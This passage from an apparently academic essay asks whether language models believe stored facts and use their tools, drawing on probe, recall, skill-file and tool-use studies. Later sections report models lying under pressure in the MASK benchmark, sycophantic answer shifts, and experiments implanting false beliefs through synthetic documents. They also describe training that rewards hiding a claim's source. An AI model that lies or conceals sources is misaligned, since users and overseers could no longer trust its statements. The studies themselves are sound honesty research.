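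Uniformity requires the network to mark truth in the same way whatever the subject. If a method for detecting what the network marks as true works for cities but fails for numbers, we can't rely on it where we don't already know the answers, which is where we would most want to use it. Some evidence suggests that networks don't fully meet this requirement. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss experiments in which the pattern of activations marking truth differed even between positive and negated statements about cities. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, suggest that networks contain both general and narrow markers of truth. Their probes worked well across most subjects but failed on sycophantic lies, told to please the listener.

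The last standard, use, requires the network to rely on its marks when it produces text. Researchers can test this by changing the activations so that a true statement carries the mark of a false one, then checking whether the model's answers get worse. However, the effect of this change is hard to predict because behaviour depends on goals as well as beliefs, and a model that wanted to deceive us would also need to know the truth.

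*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) applied all four standards. Large models did well on accuracy. Changing their activations along the direction the probe found reliably changed what they did, as the use standard requires. Coherence was only moderate. The models marked truth consistently across subjects when the probes had learned from varied data. Results were especially good for single attention heads, small components that move information from one part of the text to another. The paper concludes that language models can have beliefs, according to some standard philosophical accounts.

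This is better evidence than accuracy alone because it shows that the representation affects behaviour. Friedman and Duede still doubt that probes can distinguish believing a claim from accepting it for some purpose, as a lawyer might accept a client's innocence during a trial. They would vary the evidence and the practical stakes to see what changes, which is more a test of whether the model endorses a claim than of whether it stores it.

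The four standards assess a network's general way of marking truth, though, and a network could meet them all while failing to use a particular fact. Gemma 2 might have a good marker of truth that guides most of its answers, but on the B58 the model's own verdict did not reflect the probe's preference for Volvo Buses. The standards also don't cover how beliefs should persist over time, a question that Herrmann and Levinstein leave open. A probe reads activations, so it finds at most an occurrent state, which arises while the network processes some text. To infer a *standing* belief, we need to know how reliably the network enters that state, and in which situations.

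### Stored but out of reach

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, studied this through models' answers, by asking about the same fact in different situations. A model may answer wrongly because it never stored the fact (the empty shelf) or because it stored the fact but can't retrieve it (the lost key). They wrote ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

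To test storage, they gave the model the Wikipedia text just before the fact, typically about 100 words, and had it complete the sentence. In a second version, they replaced that sentence with a question. Both tasks resemble the model's training. Neither allowed reasoning, so the model couldn't easily work out an answer it hadn't stored. To test knowledge, they asked four questions without the article, each with and without reasoning. Two were direct, meaning that the answer comes after the question's subject in the source text, and two were reversed.

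The model answered everything eight times, and its grade on a question was the share of right answers among those that were clearly right or wrong. This leaves out refusals, so a model that declined six times and was right twice would score 100%, but such replies were rare. If *E* is the set of storage tasks for a fact, *Q* the set of knowledge questions and *g* the grade, then

$$\text{encoded} \iff g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for some } q \in E,$$

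$$\text{known} \iff g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for every } q \in Q.$$

Suppose the imagined assistant was trained on an article naming Alan Stevenson as the builder of the Skerryvore lighthouse. The scores below are invented.

| Task | Right without reasoning | Right with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Complete the article's sentence naming the builder | 8 of 8 | not run |
| Name the builder after reading the same text | 7 of 8 | not run |
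| "Who built the Skerryvore lighthouse?" | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| "Which engineer was responsible for Skerryvore?" | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| "Which lighthouse did Alan Stevenson complete in 1844?" | 2 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| "What did Alan Stevenson finish building in 1844?" | 1 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

The assistant has encoded the fact, since success on either of the first two tasks would be enough to show this. It doesn't know the fact without reasoning, because it fails both reversed questions, but it does know it with reasoning. Calderon and colleagues would therefore classify the fact as "recall with thinking".

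The same answers look different under the other definition. Suppose that when the assistant answers the question about 1844 without reasoning, it says Bell Rock 60% of the time, Skerryvore 25%, and each of three other lighthouses 5%. Skerryvore, the right answer, outranks three of the four wrong ones, so *K* is 0.75 when we score by the probability of producing each answer. Now suppose someone shows the assistant all five names in turn, and it rates Skerryvore the most likely to be correct. Scored by those ratings, *K* is 1, and a probe can't do better. So the assistant has no hidden knowledge on this question, although it usually names the wrong lighthouse.

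The rule for knowing a fact requires a model to do well enough on every question, but it sets a low bar for each one. A model that answers each of the four questions correctly five times out of eight counts as knowing the fact, with 20 right answers out of 32, but a model that gets three questions right every time and the last one four times out of eight doesn't, even though it has 28. The separate grades are more useful than the label for predicting behaviour.

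### How much reasoning recovers

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The strongest had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall 25–33% of the facts without reasoning and 11–12% with it. Among the smaller Gemma 3 models, an increase from 1 billion to 27 billion weights cut the share of facts that a model hadn't encoded from 85% to 23%. The share of encoded facts that a model couldn't recall did not fall in the same way. Missing facts therefore caused fewer mistakes in larger models, and failure to recall encoded facts caused a larger share of the mistakes that remained.

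The models failed more often on obscure facts and reversed questions. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Among the facts it had encoded, it could recall 84.6% of the popular ones without reasoning but only 63.3% of the obscure ones. GPT-5 passed 82.9% of the direct questions about facts it had encoded and 74% of the reversed ones. When the team turned the questions into multiple choice, reversed ones were no harder than direct ones for any model, and for nine models they were easier, so it is doubtful that the models had stored the facts in only one direction. They could recognise an answer that they couldn't produce, which is the last stage Schwitzgebel expected before forgetting his number completely.

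In the models built to reason before answering, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but didn't otherwise know. Their repeated answers to a question also became more consistent with reasoning, which suggests that it did more than give them extra chances to hit on the right answer. Reasoning recovered only 5–20% of the facts that the models had not encoded, which suggests that they weren't mostly working the answers out from other facts. If they had been, the recovered items would be new conclusions and not old beliefs. Calderon and colleagues admit that inference would explain part of this difference, since a model that hasn't stored a fact may also lack the facts it would need to infer it. But a fact such as where a band played its first concert is hard to infer from other facts, so reasoning more likely brought up related material that served as a cue.

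They also suggest another interpretation of hidden knowledge. A model might state a fact in the right context even if the fact seems accessible only through a probe. Gemma 2 might name Volvo Buses if it had to continue an article about the B58, but Gekhman and colleagues used neither article text nor reasoning. This interpretation seems plausible, but neither team tested it on the other's questions. If it is right, the model's failure to give the answer in 1,000 attempts is specific to one prompt. The model would have stored the answer in a form it can use, although a user who just asked the question would hardly ever get it.

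### Which stored facts pass the tests?

The strongest models in the Calderon study could recall roughly two thirds of the facts immediately, however the team phrased the question. These facts easily pass the test of availability. The models could recall another 10–20% only with reasoning, so those facts pass for an assistant that always reasons before it answers and fail for one that doesn't, even if the two have identical weights. A user who asks for a quick reply may not get these facts.

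The 11–12% that reasoning couldn't recover are harder to judge, because a model fails the strict rule if it misses even one question. If it answers the direct questions but misses a reversed one, the fact is available in some situations and not in others. Many human beliefs are like this, and how to describe such partial matches is a separate problem. But if the model produces the fact only after 100 words of the original article, it resembles someone who can recite a line of a poem only after hearing the lines before it. She has stored the line, but if she can't use it in any other way, we would hesitate to say that she believes what it says.

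Facts that only a probe can find fail the test of availability. On Schwitzgebel's view they aren't beliefs either, because the model doesn't state them and, in a case like the B58, doesn't prefer them when it is shown them. The model may even fit the pattern for a false belief. Gemma 2 would answer BMW about three times in four if asked who makes the B58, and someone ordering spare parts would do better to expect that answer than to rely on the probe's ranking. Those who think of beliefs as stored items could say that the true belief is present but blocked, but they would need evidence that it affects something the model does, and a probe's success doesn't provide that evidence.

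We can't learn much about typical use from either experiment, because every question asked for the fact. We can't watch a model retrieve a fact from its weights in a separate step, as we can with a memory file, so we would have to see whether the fact affects replies to people who don't ask for it. For example, someone might want a tour of Alan Stevenson's lighthouses, or ask the assistant to check a caption that credits Skerryvore to another engineer. In such cases, a model might fail to use facts that it states when asked, as the systems with memory files often did. Some of the two thirds that models recall at once may therefore still fail the test of typical use. The test of endorsement covers whether the assistant relies on a fact once it has retrieved it.

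## Do tools that an agent leaves unused count as its own capabilities?

Tools are easier to study than facts in a model's weights, because an agent has to write a request each time it uses a tool, and the scaffold can record every request and result. These records show that the imagined assistant uses its calculator about one time in fifty, but they don't settle whether a tool it uses so rarely is part of what it can do.

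### How an agent comes to use a tool

An agent learns about a calculator or a search engine from a short description that the scaffold puts in its prompt. It has to decide to call the tool, write the call correctly and then use the result. Many agents also have stored instruction files, which developers call "skills". One might explain how to fill in a particular tax form, for example. (The term "skill file" will keep these apart from skills in the ordinary sense.)

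*Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents choose among these files. At first the prompt contains only each file's name and description. The agent uses these to judge whether a file is relevant, and it sees the instructions only if it opens the file. Even excellent instructions therefore have no effect if the description gives the agent no reason to open the file.

An agent can fail each of the three tests at a different step. It fails the test of typical use if it doesn't call a relevant tool or open a relevant file. It fails the test of availability if it tries but gets nothing useful, perhaps because it writes the call incorrectly or its search misses the right document. It fails the test of endorsement if it has the result in its prompt but answers as if it didn't.

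Even moderate rates of omission add up over a long task. Lee and colleagues calculate that if a task needs four skill files and the agent opens each with an independent probability of 0.6, it will open all four only about 13% of the time. Success doesn't show that an agent opened a file, because it may have succeeded without it. They therefore propose giving an agent the same task many times and counting how often it opens the file. If it does so in 60 trials out of 60, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is above 95%.

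Opening a file and following it are separate abilities, as Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *Skill-Use*. They tested eight models on 177 tasks, each with a relevant skill file, in two scaffolds called Claude Code and Codex. They scored each run as

$$SU = g\,(0.7\,C + 0.3\,B),$$

where *g* is 1 if the agent opened the file and 0 if it didn't, *C* is the weighted share of the prescribed steps that it followed, and *B* is the weighted share of the file's prohibitions that it respected. The best average was 0.613, for GPT-5.5 in Claude Code. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored only 0.250 in the same scaffold, which makes it look much worse at following instructions. But when DeepSeek opened the file, it followed 59% of the steps, compared with 63% for GPT-5.5. The main difference was that DeepSeek opened the file in 32% of its runs and GPT-5.5 in 97%.

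In Codex, DeepSeek opened the file in 65% of its runs, twice as often as before. GPT-5.5 still opened it nearly every time but followed only 49% of the steps. Neither model's weights had changed, so these rates describe a model together with its scaffold.

### When agents overlook the right file

In October 2026, Liu, Chen and Zhang tested what happens as the number of skill files grows (*Lost in Implicit Routing*). They used 82 tasks from a benchmark that supplies the right files for each task and a program to check the result. They kept the right files installed and added up to 1,000 irrelevant ones. Three models attempted every task three times in each condition.

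With no irrelevant files, the agents opened 73.6% of the right ones on average. With 1,000 irrelevant files, they opened only 27.4%, and the share of runs in which they opened no file at all rose from 9.3% to 51.6%. Wrong files seldom misled the agents, who opened them in only about 7% of these runs.

Perhaps the models could no longer recognise the right files in such a long list. To check, the team gave them the same tasks and the same list of the right files and 1,000 irrelevant ones, but asked them only to choose files.

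| Model | Right files opened while doing the task | Right files picked when only choosing |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 20.9% | 82.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 40.5% | 80.7% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5% | 58.4% |

The models could still recognise most of the right files, but they often didn't open them while working on something else. Similarly, the assistants with memory files could state a user's allergy when asked, but failed to apply it to a recipe.

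The details of the irrelevant files mattered more than the length of the list. On ten of the tasks, Liu, Chen and Zhang replaced those details with placeholders of about the same length, and the share of right files that agents opened rose from 18.6% to 63.9%. Replacing only the descriptions raised it almost as much. The team suggests that each description works like a small extra instruction ("open this file if...") that competes with the task. This interpretation is based on the agents' behavior, since nobody examined the networks' activations.

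Reminding the agents to consider their skill files before starting raised the share only to 44.6%. In one of these runs, GLM-5 had to program a car's adaptive cruise control. It wrote that it would load three files, on feedback controllers, vehicle motion and performance measures, but it opened only the one on controllers, and the run failed. If Otto said he would check his notebook and then set off without looking, we would say only that he meant to consult it.

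More often, it seems, the agent never planned to use the right file, so broken plans of this kind were probably not the main problem. The agents' first plans named only 39.9% of the right files, slightly fewer than they went on to open. MiniMax, for example, wrote a detailed plan for an interactive chart that didn't mention the skill file on such charts, and that run failed too.

The agents' success rate fell less than their use of the files. The chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded dropped from 51.6% to 38.6%, still above the models' 29% without any skill files. In a smaller check, the share of the right files that Claude Opus 4.6 opened fell from 81.3% to 30.9%, while its success rate fell only from 64.9% to 62.2%. A developer who measured only success would hardly notice that the agent had stopped opening most of the right files.

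### Calling a tool and using the result

An agent can also call a tool and then ignore the result. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, July 2026) measured this with 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them, the model needs a tool, which returns an invented value that differs from the one the model is likely to remember, so an answer containing the invented value must have come from the tool. In the other 250, the same tools are available, but the model should answer directly.

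Soni distinguishes four failures. A model may skip a tool it needs, ignore the result, add invented details to the result, or call a tool when it doesn't need one. Grok-4.3, the best of the 19 models in the main comparison, called the tool and used the result properly in 86.33% of the tasks that needed one. It skipped the tool in 11.80%, ignored the result in 1.74% and invented details in 0.13%. Skipping the tool was the most common failure on these tasks for every model except Llama-3.1-8B.

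Soni reports these failures as shares of all the tasks that needed a tool. Recalculating the figures shows separately how often a model called the tool and what it did with the result.

| Model | Calls a tool when it needs one | Uses the result properly after calling | Calls a tool when it needs none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 88.2% | 97.9% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 81.4% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75.8% | 82.6% | 77.7% |
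| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.4% | 59.6% | 98.4% |

Llama-3.1-8B called tools more often when it didn't need them than when it did. The presence of a tool seems to trigger its calls, rather than the need for one, so a high rate of calling is poor evidence that it recognises when a tool is relevant. The two larger Llama and Qwen models are about the same size but differ sharply in this respect, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

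This is a harsh test of reliance because the values are invented. A model that rejects a value because it contradicts what it has learned may be using good judgment, like a nurse who retakes a patient's temperature after an absurd reading.

Even a model that always calls its tool may gain nothing from it. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) compares models without a tool with models that must always use one. One small model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights, frequently failed with a calculator even on problems where it needed help. If the imagined assistant copied numbers into its calculator incorrectly, using the calculator more often wouldn't enable it to multiply.

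### When an unused tool is no loss

We shouldn't count every unused file against an agent, because some files would not have helped. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) traces 307 failures to skill files that agents had loaded, by comparing each run with one that used either no skill file or a similar one. In 125 cases the file led to a failed task, and in 182 it wasted time or computation. The files behind the failed tasks usually looked suitable but led the agent to get a task requirement wrong or leave it out. An agent would have done better to ignore such a file, so we shouldn't treat ignoring it as a failure of typical use.

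*Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared runs with and without skill files and classified what the files had done. In 65.7% of the cases, a file gave the agent a dependable procedure to follow, such as the order of setup steps and what to check. In only 4.5% did it mainly supply missing knowledge. Many skill files therefore seem to make an agent more reliable at steps it could already take. If so, an agent that leaves one unopened may still have the underlying ability.

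Tool calls can be unnecessary too. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) sorts the tool calls of DeepEyesV2, an agent that works with images, by the role they played. On tasks that involved reading text in images, 63.6% of the calls only confirmed what the agent already had, as did 56.6% of the calls on charts. On tasks that tested its understanding of the real world, 63.7% of the calls failed or contributed nothing. A right answer after a tool call therefore doesn't show that the agent needed the tool.

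### What if the agent doesn't have to choose?

An agent's performance can depend heavily on whether it chooses to open a file. Vercel, the company behind the web framework Next.js, tested an agent on programming tasks that used features too new for the models' training data, and published the results in January 2026 in *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*. The agent passed 53% of the tasks both without documentation and with it in a skill file. In 56% of cases, it never opened the skill file. With explicit instructions to use the file, it opened it more than 95% of the time and passed 79% of the tasks. It passed 100% when Vercel put an index of the documentation in a text file that was always in the agent's prompt.

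The comparison behind these percentages is not entirely clean. The agent always had a compressed index of where to find each document in view, but it still had to open the documents. The index also came with an instruction to prefer the documentation to what the model had learned in training, which may account for some of the gain. The pass rates are also consistent with 10, 10, 15 and 19 passes on a suite of only 19 tasks.

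It is also odd that the skill file didn't help at all in the 44% of cases where the agent opened it unprompted. If the benefit had been proportional to use, the pass rate would have risen by about 12 points. The agent may have opened the file mainly on tasks it would have passed anyway, or, as Vercel suggests, the unused file may have distracted it on others. The agent also did better when told to explore the project before opening the file than when told that it must open the file. On one task, the stricter instruction led it to miss a necessary change to the project's settings, though it wrote the web page correctly.

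### Where does the system end?

Whether an unused tool belongs to an agent depends partly on what we count as the agent. Harding and Sharadin propose that it makes sense to treat a feature of the scaffold as part of the model to the extent that testers hold that feature fixed in every evaluation. They count only the network as the model because testers vary nearly everything else. But they think a complex scaffold, such as one that links many calls to a model, can amount to a new model.

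On this rule, the calculator is part of the assistant if every evaluation of the assistant includes it. If another laboratory tests the same network with and without a calculator, the calculator is only a background condition there. Harding and Sharadin can accept both answers, since they think the boundary should suit the purpose of the evaluation. However, the rule makes the boundary depend on what testers do, regardless of what the system does, so a calculator that the assistant never called would still count as part of it if every evaluation included one.

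The argument from Otto's notebook instead depends on how the system uses the resource, so it can include resources that the fixed-feature rule excludes, and vice versa. If every test includes a skill file that the agent never opens, the file is part of the system under the fixed-feature rule but fails the notebook test. A memory file that differs from user to user, and that testers therefore vary, isn't part of the system under the rule, but it passes the notebook test if the agent consults it and relies on it every time.

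We can accept both the fixed-feature rule and the notebook conditions. The rule identifies which system we are talking about, and the conditions help us decide what that system standingly believes or tends to do. A calculator can therefore be part of an assistant that has no tendency to use it.

### Who searches the documents?

Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, applied the notebook argument to a real system. They connected a GPT-3.5 model to a searchable database of 58 of Clark's publications and called the result Digital Andy. When a user asks a question, an app searches the database for similar passages and adds them to the model's prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The model couldn't explain Clark's term "wideware" with its usual instructions and no access to the database, but Digital Andy could.

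Digital Andy also shows that availability depends on how a store is organised. The system could answer a question about Clark's cat, Lolo, when its database held his work in separate paragraphs. When the work was split into longer sections instead, the search missed the relevant passage and the system couldn't answer.

Smart and colleagues consider the objection that the database may be redundant as Digital Andy's memory. When they told the model to answer as Clark, it did almost as well on some questions without the database, so it must have learned some of his work in training. They reply that Inga could also carry a notebook. If she relied on it to find the museum, it would guide her in the same way that Otto's guides him, even if she could have remembered the address. The test is whether the system actually uses the stored text.

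They find the other objection harder to answer. Otto decides to open his notebook, whereas Digital Andy's app retrieves the passages before the model receives the question. The model could be called part of the app's extended system just as well as the database could be called part of the model's. They conclude that Digital Andy probably doesn't qualify as an extended system, though they add in a footnote that the three of them don't all agree on how important this objection is. The objection doesn't apply to a model that decides when to search.

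The objection shows that the database isn't clearly the *model's* memory, but it doesn't show that the whole product lacks a memory. The app, the model and the database can together answer questions about Lolo, and a user has little reason to care which of them did the searching. So if a developer sets up the scaffold to search automatically, the information becomes more dependable for users, but the case for calling it the model's own becomes weaker.

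If a searchable database can belong to a system, it is unclear where the system ends. In *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"*, Trott asks whether a model with a search engine includes every web page the engine covers. Trott suggests counting the model, the calls it makes and the pages it accesses in a given operation. This excludes most of the internet and works well for explaining a particular answer. But we can't complete the list until the operation is over, so we can't use it to identify the system's standing abilities.

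### Built-in, optional, searchable and installable tools

*How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) measured how an agent's success changes as the right skill files become harder to reach. The study ran Claude Opus 4.6 three times on each of 84 tasks in several conditions.

| What the agent had | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| The right files, with an order to open them all | 55.4% |
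| The right files, to open or not | 51.2% |
| The right files mixed with distracting ones | 43.5% |
| A search over about 34,000 files, including the right ones | 40.1% |
| The same search without the right ones | 38.4% |
| No skill files | 35.4% |

When the agent could choose, it opened all the right files in only 49% of its runs. When it had to search for them, most of the benefit disappeared, even though the files were still in the collection.

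The files that the agent is ordered to open are the closest of these to a built-in tool. In the clearest case of a built-in tool, the scaffold sends every multiplication to a calculator, so the whole system can multiply and regularly does. With an optional tool, the agent can do the task if an ordinary instruction gets it to use the tool successfully, but whether it tends to do the task depends on how often it uses the tool. Opening more files doesn't always improve results. Kimi K2.5 opened at least one file in 86% of its runs, compared with 62% for Claude, but it did no better when ordered to open every file than when it chose freely.

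Searching a store adds another step that can fail. The best search method in the study put 65.5% of the right files among its first five results. We should therefore credit an agent only with what it can regularly find and use from its store, which may vary a good deal from one subject to another.

A tool that the agent could install is even further from being ready to use, because the agent has to discover it, download it and perhaps get permission. Liu, Chen and Zhang cite an analysis in which one collection of skill files grew from 2,179 to 40,285 in less than three weeks. If agents already had every ability they could install, the number of files behind their abilities would have grown eighteenfold without any change to the agents. It makes more sense to say that an agent has a standing ability to find and install tools, and gains the more specific ability once it has installed one, just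 as a person who is able to learn French can speak it only after learning it.

The comparison is weaker for an agent that can install a tool in seconds without asking anyone. Someone deciding whether to give such an agent access to a company's computers should plan for the tools it could easily install as well as those it already has.

### What the model, the agent and the user can do

Trott warns that the claim "language models can do arithmetic" may mislead someone choosing software for a maths tutor if the evidence came from a model with a calculator. The claim might be about the model, the agent that includes the calculator, or a person using the agent. Their abilities can differ widely, even in a simple case.

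Suppose that the imagined assistant's network gets 30% of eight-digit multiplications right when asked a plain question. With the calculator connected, it uses it on 2% of such questions and always gets those right. If these questions are no harder or easier than the rest, its overall success rate is

$$0.02 \times 100\% + 0.98 \times 30\% = 31.4\%.$$

Now suppose that a user adds "use the calculator", and the assistant does so 98% of the time. Its success rate rises to 98.6%. (All of these numbers are invented.)

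The agent can therefore multiply eight-digit numbers with the calculator, since a short, ordinary instruction is enough to make it do so. It doesn't tend to use the calculator when simply asked for a product, and it then performs hardly better than the network alone. The calculator doesn't make the network any better at multiplying by itself. Users who have never heard of the calculator will get a wrong answer more than two times in three, even though those who know about it can get almost every product right.

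A user's abilities can also go beyond the agent's. Harding and Sharadin point out that inexperienced programmers might be able to create harmful software using a model even if the model couldn't create it alone. For example, the model might write each part correctly but be unable to fit the parts together, and the user might do that by hand. Conversely, an agent may have a tool that its developer reserves for staff, so the agent can do things that ordinary users can't get it to do. Disconnecting a tool limits the agent but may not limit a user who can run the network in another scaffold and reconnect the tool.

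## What would count as an AI system endorsing what it stores?

An agent that ignores a result its tool has returned hasn't endorsed that result. Evidence that a system does endorse something is harder to identify, because a language model can write a sentence without treating it as true. The imagined assistant might write "Robert Stevenson built Skerryvore" when quoting a mistaken guidebook, playing a muddled tourist or listing common errors about lighthouses. The sentence would be evidence of a false belief only if the assistant gave it as its own answer to a plain question.

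The philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that a sentence such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it, because asserting something presents it as what one believes. Reading the sentence aloud from a worksheet is fine, because the reader isn't asserting it. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether 12 models could distinguish the two cases. When a character read the first half of such a sentence from a worksheet and then added that she didn't believe it, models that could reason before answering accepted it 53 percentage points more often than when she asserted the whole sentence. For an ordinary sentence, the worksheet raised acceptance by only 6 points.

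So models can distinguish asserting a sentence from merely voicing it, at least when judging other speakers. But Zheng and colleagues also found that the models' judgments about what a speaker might believe didn't match what they would say in that speaker's position. Some models named Moore in more than 89% of their written reasoning, which suggests they were applying a rule they had read about. Applying that rule doesn't show that a model's own assertions express anything it believes.

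### Does a stored state answer to truth?

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, argue that a state is a belief only if being false makes it defective. Carrying information or representing the world isn't enough, since imagining also represents the world. Someone who isn't head chef at a French restaurant can imagine that she is without making a mistake, but she is mistaken if she believes it.

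Pretraining seems to set a different standard. If the training text often repeats the myth that people use only 10% of their brains, a state that leads the model to repeat the myth is working correctly, even though the myth is false. The same argument applies if the model has built an elaborate internal picture of the world, because that picture serves to predict text, and a false picture that predicted equally well would be no worse. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that models that have only been pretrained generally have no beliefs.

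They think other models may have them. Post-training can reward true answers, a camera can make a model's states respond to what is in front of it, and a developer can choose training text because it is true. In each case, truth becomes part of what the internal states are for. They admit that the connection to truth may be looser, since human raters reward what they think is true.

This account makes belief depend on history. Suppose two developers end up with identical networks, one by training on text chosen because it was true and the other by training on text that happened to be true. Only the first network could have beliefs, even though both would answer every question alike. The account may be right about what the states are *for*, but it doesn't help predict what either network will do.

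A version of the standard based on present behaviour is more useful here. If a system treats an item as answerable to truth, evidence that the item is false should tend to make the system stop relying on it. Such evidence need not end a daydream or pretence. The woman who imagines being a chef can carry on imagining it after someone reminds her that she is an accountant.

### Four ways to endorse something

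The word "endorsement" could mean at least four things. A system might:

1. say yes when someone asks whether the item is true;
2. rely on the item in tasks that don't ask about it;
3. keep the item when someone challenges it;
4. approve the item after reflecting on it.

The rate of endorsement defined earlier (the share of retrieved items that a system then uses) is closest to the second of these. A system can pass any one and fail the others.

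### Saying yes when asked

Hofweber and colleagues turn assent into a measure of how strongly a model believes something. Ask "Is it the case that *p*?", add up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing, and do the same for all the ways of disagreeing. The strength of the belief is then

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p)+ds(p)},$$

where *as* is the probability of assent and *ds* the probability of dissent. Suppose the assistant agrees that Alan Stevenson built Skerryvore with probability 0.60, disagrees with probability 0.15 and otherwise avoids the question. The strength of its belief is 0.60/0.75, or 0.80. Evasions drop out, much as refusals drop out of Harding and Sharadin's test of ability.

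Assent is easy to measure and applies to any claim, but models can assent too readily. Gemma 2 readily accepted both BMW and Volvo Buses as the maker of the B58, so on this measure it would strongly believe two incompatible things. A model may also favour the word "yes" or "no" whatever the question. Huang and Zhang (2026) checked for this in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* by asking models both whether an action was wrong and whether it was acceptable. A consistent model says yes to exactly one. Without pressure from a user, the bias towards one word was at most 6.6 points on moral questions, but after a user stated a contrary opinion with certainty, one model's answers shifted towards "no" by 26.4 points.

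Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that the measure also fails for models that can lie. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tried to separate what a model states from what it believes in *The MASK Benchmark*. In each of 1,500 examples, one prompt pressures the model to make a false statement, perhaps in a press release, and others ask about the same fact neutrally. They asked the neutral question three times and, for yes-or-no facts, added two indirect questions. If the model's neutral answers were inconsistent, they counted it as having no belief about the fact. If its neutral answers agreed with one another but not with its statement under pressure, they counted the statement as a lie.

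Of the ten models whose rates they list, Grok 2 lied most often, in 63% of the examples, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet least often, in 26.6%. Of the leading models they compare in detail, none was explicitly honest in more than 46% of the examples, and the other responses were lies or evasions. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60).

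Later honesty scores vary widely. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores of about 45% for most of the models it compares, but 88.3% for gpt-oss-120b. Developers can also change how honest a model is. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that adjusting Llama 3.3's activations while the model ran raised its score from 53.6% to as much as 81.2%.

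These experiments show that a model's statement under pressure can be a poor guide to its answers elsewhere. They still rely on what the model says, because the benchmark defines its "belief" as the answer it gives when nobody is pressing it. That is a sensible choice, since a neutral question gives the model no obvious reason to mislead. But a model that consistently misled people, even in reply to neutral questions, would get a perfect score for honesty.

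### Relying on an implanted fact

A model that relies on an item in other tasks is less likely to give a false impression of endorsing it. To study this reliance, researchers can give a model a false belief, so they know exactly what to look for. Slocum, Minder and colleagues did this in *Believe It or Not* (2025) with 24 false claims, including that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F) and that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. They tried three methods on Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights: writing persuasive instructions into its prompt, editing its weights directly, and training it on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the claim as true.

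They then gave the model tasks where the claim mattered but nobody asked about it. For the cakes, the model might have to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial kitchen, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run. They also told the model to scrutinise what it had learned, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns.

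| How the claim got in | Use in other tasks | When told to scrutinise it | In a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | high | falls sharply | often abandoned |
| Direct edits to the weights | low | low | low |
| Training on documents | high | falls slightly | mostly kept |

Claims that contradicted basic knowledge, like the one about gravity, were less secure even after training on documents. The results for instructions show why relying on a claim isn't enough to count as endorsing it. The model wrote oven software for 450°F, as a believer would, but gave up the claim when pressed. An engineer who works from a client's figures "for the sake of argument" does the same. Slocum and colleagues also told a model to *pretend* that a claim was true. The model did well when they simply asked about the claim, but badly when they told it to scrutinise its own reasoning.

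Ordinary truth probes of the network's internals classed most of the claims as true whether they came from instructions or from training, so they didn't separate the two cases either. A more demanding probe, built to find any difference between implanted falsehoods and genuine knowledge, detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible of those implanted by training on documents. Even a detectable difference doesn't prove that the system disbelieves a claim, because the probe may have detected a quirk of the invented documents.

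A model can also rely on a claim while attributing it to a source ("the notes I was given say 450°F") instead of asserting it ("bakers use 450°F"). Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, counted a reply only if it asserted the claim. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on documents about false facts, with each document's fact in a special part of the prompt, and then put new facts there. On simple questions, the original model acted on a new fact without mentioning the prompt in 9% of its replies. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

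The trained model still backed down when challenged more often than a model trained on documents about that one fact. Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for acting on a fact without naming the prompt as its source. This raised the rate on several tests but made those tests harder to interpret, since the model might have learned to assert the fact or only to stop mentioning its source. A separate analysis of the model's activations found no sign that it represented the facts as false, which is some evidence against mere concealment.

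### Keeping an answer under challenge

A test of whether an AI system believes a stored claim should check whether the system gives the claim up for good reasons and keeps it otherwise. It shouldn't require the system to keep the claim regardless of evidence, since someone who believes the museum is on 53rd Street should change her mind when she sees that it has moved. The test therefore has to record which answers the system drops and why.

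Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked small open models multiple-choice questions, told them "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and let them reply before answering again. After replies of up to 1,024 tokens, Qwen3-4B had abandoned 13.6% of its right answers and corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones. If *a* is the share of answers that were right at first, *k* the share of right answers it abandons and *c* the share of wrong answers it corrects, then accuracy changes by

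$$\Delta = (1-a)c - ak.$$

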